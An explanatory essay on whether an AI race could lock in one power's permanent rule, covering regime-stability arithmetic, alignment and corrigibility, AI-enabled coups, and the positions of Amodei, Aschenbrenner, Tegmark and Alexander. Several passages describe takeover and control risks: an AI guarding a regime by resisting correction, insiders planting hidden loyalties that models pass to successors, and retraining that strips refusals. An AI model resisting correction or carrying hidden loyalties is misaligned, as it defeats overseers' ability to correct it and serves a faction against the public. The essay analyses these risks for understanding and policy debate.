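|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A regime with a 1% risk of ending each year would probably not last a century. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly risk below about one in 1.4 million.

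Lock-in also requires removing nearly every cause of collapse, because the separate risks add up. If foreign enemies, revolts, succession and coups each had a 1% chance of ending a regime in any year, the regime would have about a 2% chance of lasting a century. If AI completely removed three of these dangers, that chance would rise only to 37%.

But using the average yearly risk of a regime ending can mislead. Suppose AI is equally likely to leave that risk at 1% or reduce it to 0.01%. The regime then has about a 45% chance of lasting a thousand years, because it would probably survive if the risk were 0.01%. Calculating from the average risk, about 0.5%, would wrongly put the chance below 1%. Even if extreme stability had only a 5% chance, the chance of a thousand-year regime would be about 4.5%, provided somebody gained world power and tried to keep it. The history of short-lived regimes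 is therefore reassuring only to the extent that it shows AI could not make one far more stable.

Published estimates of the overall danger are lower, because someone must first gain that power. According to Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours put the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1%. The two estimates are closer than they look, since 5% spread evenly over ten centuries is about 0.5% per century. Both are guesses, and Caplan made his long before modern AI.

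### Why lock-in depends on alignment

Finnveden and colleagues assume that developers can make AI pursue the goals they choose. If developers can't, perfect copying would preserve the AI's faults too. Developers can correct today's models every few months, but an AI that guards a permanent regime would have to resist correction, even by people who had found a real mistake in it. Developers would need to get its goals right before they handed over power, and have good reason to be confident that they had.

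A country that races because it fears permanent Chinese rule is assuming that China could align the AI needed for such rule, even in a hurry. If China could not, the AI's goals might be locked in instead of China's.

### What could still end the winner's rule

An aligned AI obeys whoever controls it, and other people may want that control. Plotters in an ordinary army have to win over many officers, but plotters in an automated state might need only the few people who can change the AI's instructions. Requiring several people to approve any change would make a coup harder, but those people could still fall out with each other. The danger is probably greatest while the system is being built. A coup would not necessarily free anyone else, because the new rulers would inherit the same machines. Foreign countries might still be dominated by the same country under different leaders.

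Rulers can also change their minds. Influential Americans seriously considered giving up the nuclear monopoly while they still had it, and an elected government that dominated the world might hesitate to bind all its successors. But each new government would be tempted to make its rule irreversible, and only one would have to do it. If the dominant country elected a government every four years, and each had a 2% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would within a century is about 40%.

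A state may collapse if it can't adapt to threats its founders didn't foresee, such as a new weapon or an unfamiliar disease. One possible answer is to let the AI change its methods but not its goals, and to keep copies of it in many places in case of disaster. The copies protect against a flood or a bomb much better than against a design flaw, because identical copies could all fail in the same way. The calculation for three copies assumed independent errors, but a clever attacker would look for an error they shared. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson adds that even a ruler of the whole Earth would meet competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. This is an objection to the claim that dominance would last forever, but the competition wouldn't help anyone who lived before then.

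The most immediate obstacle is that rivals may keep enough AI to resist. The winner would have to stop every other country from training powerful systems and find any hidden copies of existing ones. The 1946 plan held that controlling the bomb would require international ownership of all uranium, and AI is already much more widespread than atomic technology was then. A nuclear-armed country could refuse to let the winner's inspectors in. If it also had its own AI, it could improve its defences and help other countries to resist. The winner would then have to choose between attacking that country and accepting a limit to its own power.

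## What the winner's values would mean for everyone else

How bad it would be to live under a dominant country, even for a few years, depends on what the people in charge want. Advocates of racing usually name the winner as "America" or "China", but particular people give an AI system its orders. If an American company built superintelligence first, those people might be the elected government, a faction around the president, the company's executives, or one engineer who had secretly altered the model. Each of these would count as an American victory, though most Americans would presumably want only the first.

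In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei ranks the actors he fears most. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, because China combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and high-tech surveillance. Democracies that are competitive in AI come second, and other undemocratic countries that merely host large data centres come third. AI companies come fourth, which he admits is awkward to say as the head of one. They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, but they could use their products to influence tens or hundreds of millions of people.

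### Whom an aligned AI would obey

An AI that reliably obeyed its operators would not take power for itself, but it would help them take power if they wanted to. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) distinguishes a takeover catastrophe, in which AI disempowers humanity, from a misuse catastrophe, in which some people use AI to subjugate the rest. Alignment makes a takeover less likely, but it can also make misuse possible, since a dictator could not run a robot police force that ignored or misread his orders.

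Another philosopher, Simon Friederich, argued that a fully aligned AGI would by definition try to do whatever its operators wanted, so alignment must increase the danger of misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that this depends on whose goals the AI shares. If it serves one ministry, the ministry can use it against everyone else, but if it gave weight to the interests of every person and every other being that matters morally, there would be no outsiders for it to harm.

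In practice, though, whoever trains a model can usually retrain it. The methods that teach a model to refuse dangerous requests can also teach it to stop refusing. A user who wants to misuse a model has to find a way around its training, but a developer that won the race, or a government that could coerce that developer, could change the training itself.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also distinguish static from dynamic alignment. A statically aligned AI shares its makers' present goals, while a dynamically aligned one follows their goals as they change. Suppose a democracy builds a powerful AI and an aspiring dictator later wins an election. A dynamically aligned AI would serve the new ruler as faithfully as it served the previous government. A statically aligned AI might refuse, but it might also resist a good government trying to correct a mistake in the AI's goals. Safety researchers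 often want AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct it, but corrigibility would also let a dictator redirect it.

Alignment also comes in degrees. An AI might be aligned well enough not to seize power, but not well enough for anyone to carry out a long, complicated coup with it. Another partly aligned AI could let someone do one catastrophic thing and still escape control later. A developer in a hurry seems more likely to end up with the second, worse kind, because it needs a useful AI now and can put off finding out whether that AI is safe.

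Some measures should reduce the risk of both AI takeover and misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest outside risk assessments, clear liability for harm, and anything that makes the race less intense. Research on robustness may also help, because it makes a model harder to trick without giving anyone finer control over its goals. But more money for ordinary alignment research may make takeover less likely and misuse more likely. A country therefore can't rely on alignment research alone to make its own victory safe, although this is no reason to leave AI misaligned.

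### Which restrictions even a good ruler might need

An autocracy that ran on AI would not depend on people who might refuse its orders. Amodei imagines AI that reads all the world's electronic communications and lists everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never openly said so. A personal AI agent might also collect information about its owner over years and gradually change the owner's opinions. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, adds robot police and near-perfect lie detection. A government with these tools could control where people travelled and what they taught their children.

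A ruler with good intentions might also need to impose some restrictions. If advanced AI made it easy to design a weapon that nobody could defend against, such as an engineered disease, any group with its own AI might threaten everyone. The ruler would then have a strong reason to stop others from building advanced AI.

| Restriction | What a tyrant could use it for | What a well-meaning ruler might need |
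|---|---|---|
| Ban on rival AI | Denying opponents the means to resist | Probably a ban on the most dangerous systems |
| Surveillance | Finding and punishing dissent | Monitoring of chips, data centres and some laboratories |
| Censorship | Suppressing criticism and awkward facts | Secrecy about weapon designs and the weights of dangerous models |
| Limits on movement | Stopping people from escaping or organising | Checks on dangerous materials, but few on people |
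| Limits on belief | Enforcing loyalty or an official ideology | Nothing |

However, a narrow restriction may not stay narrow. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, and better methods halve that number every year. After ten years, fewer than 100 chips would be enough, and they would fit in a small room. Inspectors who once watched a few dozen data centres would have to watch ordinary buildings, so a ruler who only wanted to prevent a disaster could end up with most of a tyrant's surveillance system.

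The ban on rival AI is the most worrying item in the table. Amodei argues that only comparably powerful AI could protect people against AI-guided drones, hacking and propaganda. This is the restriction a well-meaning ruler would most plausibly need, but it would leave everyone else defenceless if that ruler turned out to be lying or a worse one took over. It would be somewhat safer for several countries to keep powerful AI and deny it to the rest, because they could check one another, but the excluded countries would still be defenceless.

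### The fear of an authoritarian victory

Aschenbrenner bases his case against a Chinese victory on the Communist Party's record. He points to the detention of a million Uyghurs, the suppression of Hong Kong, mass surveillance, and police summoning families whose children attend protests abroad. He says he doesn't know the Party's intentions, and that it might leave other countries alone even with superintelligence. But he thinks its record is too bad for anyone to count on that.

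Aschenbrenner writes that "I don't know what the right values are", and he trusts democracy because it lets people experiment, compete and correct their mistakes. This is a better argument than claiming that American values are superior, since even someone who dislikes current American policy can accept it. But it supports an American victory only if the United States stays pluralistic after it wins. He expects a "terrible temptation" to crush opposition with superintelligence, and can only hope that the American system of government would resist it.

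Once it was clear that the United States would win, he would offer China a deal. China would accept rules against the spread of dangerous AI and in return get a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that the United States would not interfere in its affairs.

Amodei also worries about people inside autocracies. Even if several powers balanced one another, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, each could use AI to repress its own population, which would have no powerful AI of its own. He thinks the Chinese people are the likeliest victims of Chinese AI. Aschenbrenner's deal would not help them, and its promise not to interfere might protect the government that repressed them. The United States could win the race and save other countries from Chinese rule, yet leave about a sixth of humanity under the kind of government that Aschenbrenner fears.

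### The entente strategy

The "entente" strategy in Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is more ambitious. Besides gaining military superiority, a coalition of democracies would offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support in promoting democracy. Its worst adversaries would eventually be so isolated that they would be better off accepting the same bargain than continuing to compete. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

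The strategy would share power among several countries and offer something even to the losers, but with conditions. If AI produced cures for common diseases, a poor country could hardly refuse them, so its support for the coalition would not really be voluntary. The coalition's members might also be unequal if one of them owned the best AI.

Max Tegmark, who coined the phrase "suicide race" for such a contest, argued against the strategy in *The Hopium Wars*. He thinks it would almost certainly make China race too, and he expects developers to be able to build AGI before they can control it. If he is right, the coalition's values would hardly matter, because the coalition would not control its own AI.

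Tegmark would rather develop "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people with specific goals, such as medical research or driving. Each country would adopt safety standards out of self-interest, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft. Developers would have to wait to build AGI until they could give a quantitative guarantee of its safety, much as the builders of a nuclear reactor have to quantify the risk of a meltdown. He thinks this would make the United States and China much richer than either could become by dominating the other. A country with 40% of world output could multiply its income by at most 2.5 if it took everything. If tool AI made everyone five times as rich, that country would have twice the income it could get through conquest.

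The line between tool AI and AGI is the weak point of this proposal. It was easier to draw in 2024 than it is now that companies sell general-purpose agents that write software, carry out research and help build their successors. A government that adopted Tegmark's plan today would have to restrict products that already earn a lot of money, instead of just postponing a future one.

### Seizures of power inside a democracy

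Aschenbrenner's plan and the entente both require a winning democracy to stay democratic. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a small group might take over a country from within. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone inside an AI company could give its models a hidden loyalty, which the models might pass on when they helped train their successors. Or a few people could get sole access to AI that was much better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design and political strategy, and use it to plan a coup.

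Racing would make such a coup easier, as Katzke and Futerman warned. If a crash programme required its staff to have security clearances, fewer people would have access to the best AI, and haste would leave less time to check models for hidden loyalties. Leaders could also claim that the race made their new powers temporarily necessary.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to audit models for hidden loyalties and train them to refuse to help with coups. They also want more than one institution to have access to the strongest systems. Amodei also worries about too few "fingers on the button" of a drone army, and suggests that branches of government other than the executive might oversee it. He would let democracies use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home entirely.

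Publishing a model's weights would spread access much further. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think this could prevent a dangerous concentration of power, and independent researchers could study the model's safety more easily. But it would also let anyone retrain the model for harmful purposes, so it might prevent a coup but lead to more terrorism.

### Whether abundance would make the winner's identity unimportant

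Scott Alexander doubts that the winner's values should decide whether to race. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he argues that if AI brought thousands of years of progress within a few years and stayed aligned, there would be so much wealth that people would stop fighting over how to divide it. He doesn't expect Xi Jinping to put people in camps after winning, because he thinks Xi put Uyghurs in camps for fear they would revolt, and nobody could revolt against a ruler with this much power. Such a ruler could let everyone else live extremely well, as long as he was "not actively a sadist". Alexander thinks Xi, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg all meet this low standard, so he would not accept a greater risk of extinction to have one of them win instead of another.

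The economic part of his argument is strong. If the world economy grew a thousandfold and the ruler kept 99% of it, everyone else would still share ten times today's world output. The ruler would not have to be generous to give up 1%, and if a group ruled, only one or two of its members might need to care about everyone else.

His claim about repression is partly right. The political scientist Christian Davenport concluded from a large body of research that governments nearly always answer open challenges with more repression. Many rulers have also oppressed people to get cheap labour or land, and a ruler with unlimited robots would have little use for either.

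But some repression has had little to do with fear or greed:

- **Ideology.** Jews were less than 1% of Germany's population when Hitler came to power, and they were in no position to revolt. The Nazis went on deporting and murdering Jews even when their army badly needed the trains and the workers. Dozens of countries still punish gay sex, which threatens no government.
- **Status.** After the American Civil War, white Southerners built a system of segregation that made Black people show them deference in everyday life. A ruler may enjoy being above other people, and abundance cannot give everyone a high rank. Alexander half concedes this when he suggests that people will want the star systems closest to Earth because they carry higher status.

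A defender of Alexander who said the Nazis acted from fear of an imaginary Jewish conspiracy would weaken his argument, because real security does not cure that kind of fear. The Uyghur camps are a mixed case. The Chinese government was worried about separatism and terrorist attacks, but it also banned "abnormal" beards in Xinjiang and pressed Uyghurs to give up much of their religion and culture. The government might keep doing so after any danger of revolt has passed.

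Alexander expects even a mildly benevolent ruler to look after everyone, because it would cost almost nothing. A mildly intolerant ruler might enforce his views on everyone for the same reason. Past governments often left unpopular religions alone because policing every home was too expensive. With AI, a government could afford to do it, so a ruler who only slightly disliked a religion might still suppress it.

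Alexander's argument also applies only once the ruler is secure. During the months or years he spent taking power, he would have good reason to fear revolt, and other countries would have good reason to resist him. People might suffer a great deal before they saw any abundance.

Abundance would probably make most rulers less cruel, but much would still depend on who the ruler was. Alexander's judgement that Xi would do no great harm once completely secure is a guess about one man's character, and Xi might not be in charge when the race ends.

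### What governments already demand of AI

Since 2023, China has required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, and reported in 2026 that the Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. CAISI belongs to a rival government, but Pan and Xu's results are consistent with its finding. Companies have since replaced the models in both studies.

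This is good evidence that the Party would use stronger AI to control what its own citizens learn about politics, but weaker evidence of how it would treat foreigners. DeepSeek's models give some of the same answers abroad, but anyone can download and retrain them, as the American company Perplexity did in 2025 to remove the censorship. Nobody could do that if the Party had banned rival AI everywhere.

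The American government has had its own dispute with Anthropic over what AI may do. The company was willing to let Claude help the United States fight wars, but not spy on Americans en masse or kill without human control. The Pentagon demanded to use Claude for any lawful purpose, as Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026) describes. A $200 million contract collapsed, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the government also ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and told military contractors not to do business with it, even on unrelated work.

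On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin permanently blocked these measures. She found that Anthropic's products did not pose a meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A separate, narrower case was still pending in a federal appeals court at the time, according to Fortune's *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance,' and that's illegal* (2026).

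The case supports Aschenbrenner's faith in American institutions, since a company publicly defied the Pentagon, sued the government and won. A Chinese company could hardly have done the same. But the ruling protects Anthropic more than it protects the public from surveillance, because the Pentagon may still drop Claude and buy AI from another company. If five companies could supply what the Pentagon wanted and each independently had an even chance of refusing, the chance that all five would refuse would be only about 3%.

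"Every lawful use" may also allow more than it seems to. Amodei thinks it would probably be constitutional for the American government to record conversations in public places on a massive scale. Until now nobody could have sorted through all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out the attitudes and loyalties of much of the population. So he wants new laws, and perhaps a constitutional amendment. Laws would also be better than relying on companies to refuse because voters did not elect Anthropic, and a company that could decide how a superpower used its most important weapon would be one of the winners people should worry about.

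### When racing is worth the risk

A simple example shows how much the decision to race depends on how bad a rival's victory would be. Let a victory for one's own side be worth 1 and loss of control 0, and let *v* be the value of a rival's victory. (In Armstrong and colleagues' model, enmity would be 1 − *v*.) Suppose that racing raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 70%, provided that people keep control of AI, but also raises the chance of loss of control from 10% to 20%. The expected values are:

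- without racing, 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5*v*) = 0.45 + 0.45*v*;
- with racing, 0.8 × (0.7 + 0.3*v*) = 0.56 + 0.24*v*.

Racing is better only if *v* is below 0.11/0.21, or about 0.52. If alignment is easy, so that racing raises the chance of loss of control only from 1% to 2%, racing is better whenever *v* is below about 0.95. The table shows other cases with the same chances of winning.

| What racing does to the risks | Racing is better if *v* is below |
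|---|---|
| Loss of control rises from 1% to 2% | 0.95 |
| Loss of control rises from 10% to 20% | 0.52 |
| Loss of control rises from 10% to 20%, and the chance that a faction seizes power after one's own side wins rises from 10% to 20% | 0.30 |
| Loss of control rises from 10% to 30% | 0.17 |
| Loss of control rises from 10% to 40% | −0.11 |

In the third row, rule by a domestic faction is rated exactly as bad as a rival's victory. In the last row, racing makes sense only to someone who thinks a rival's victory would be worse than loss of control. That view isn't absurd, since a cruel regime that lasted for ages might be worse than extinction.

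Alexander would put *v* close to 1 for any ruler who met his low standard, so he would seldom think racing worthwhile. Aschenbrenner would put it much lower. They could also disagree about the probabilities. A commenter on Tegmark's essay suspected that Amodei thinks lasting authoritarian rule, unless somebody prevents it, is considerably more likely than loss of control, whereas many people who worry about AI safety think the opposite. Tegmark might agree with Aschenbrenner about the Chinese government and still oppose racing, because he expects the winner to lose control.

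*v* is also an average over different things a rival might do with its power. Suppose there is an 80% chance that it would rule tolerably, worth 0.8, and a 20% chance that it would rule very cruelly, worth −0.5. Then *v* is 0.54, slightly too high for racing to be the better choice in the second row of the table. If the chance of cruelty were 25%, *v* would fall to about 0.48 and racing would be the better choice. Alexander's exception for sadists therefore matters a lot, even if few potential winners are sadists.

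People in other countries would bear the same risk of losing control but might gain much less from an American victory. Suppose an American values a Chinese victory at 0.3 and an American victory at 1, while a Brazilian values them at 0.6 and 0.7. If racing by the United States raises the risk of losing control from 10% to 20%, the American's expected value rises from about 0.59 to 0.63, while the Brazilian's falls from about 0.59 to 0.54.
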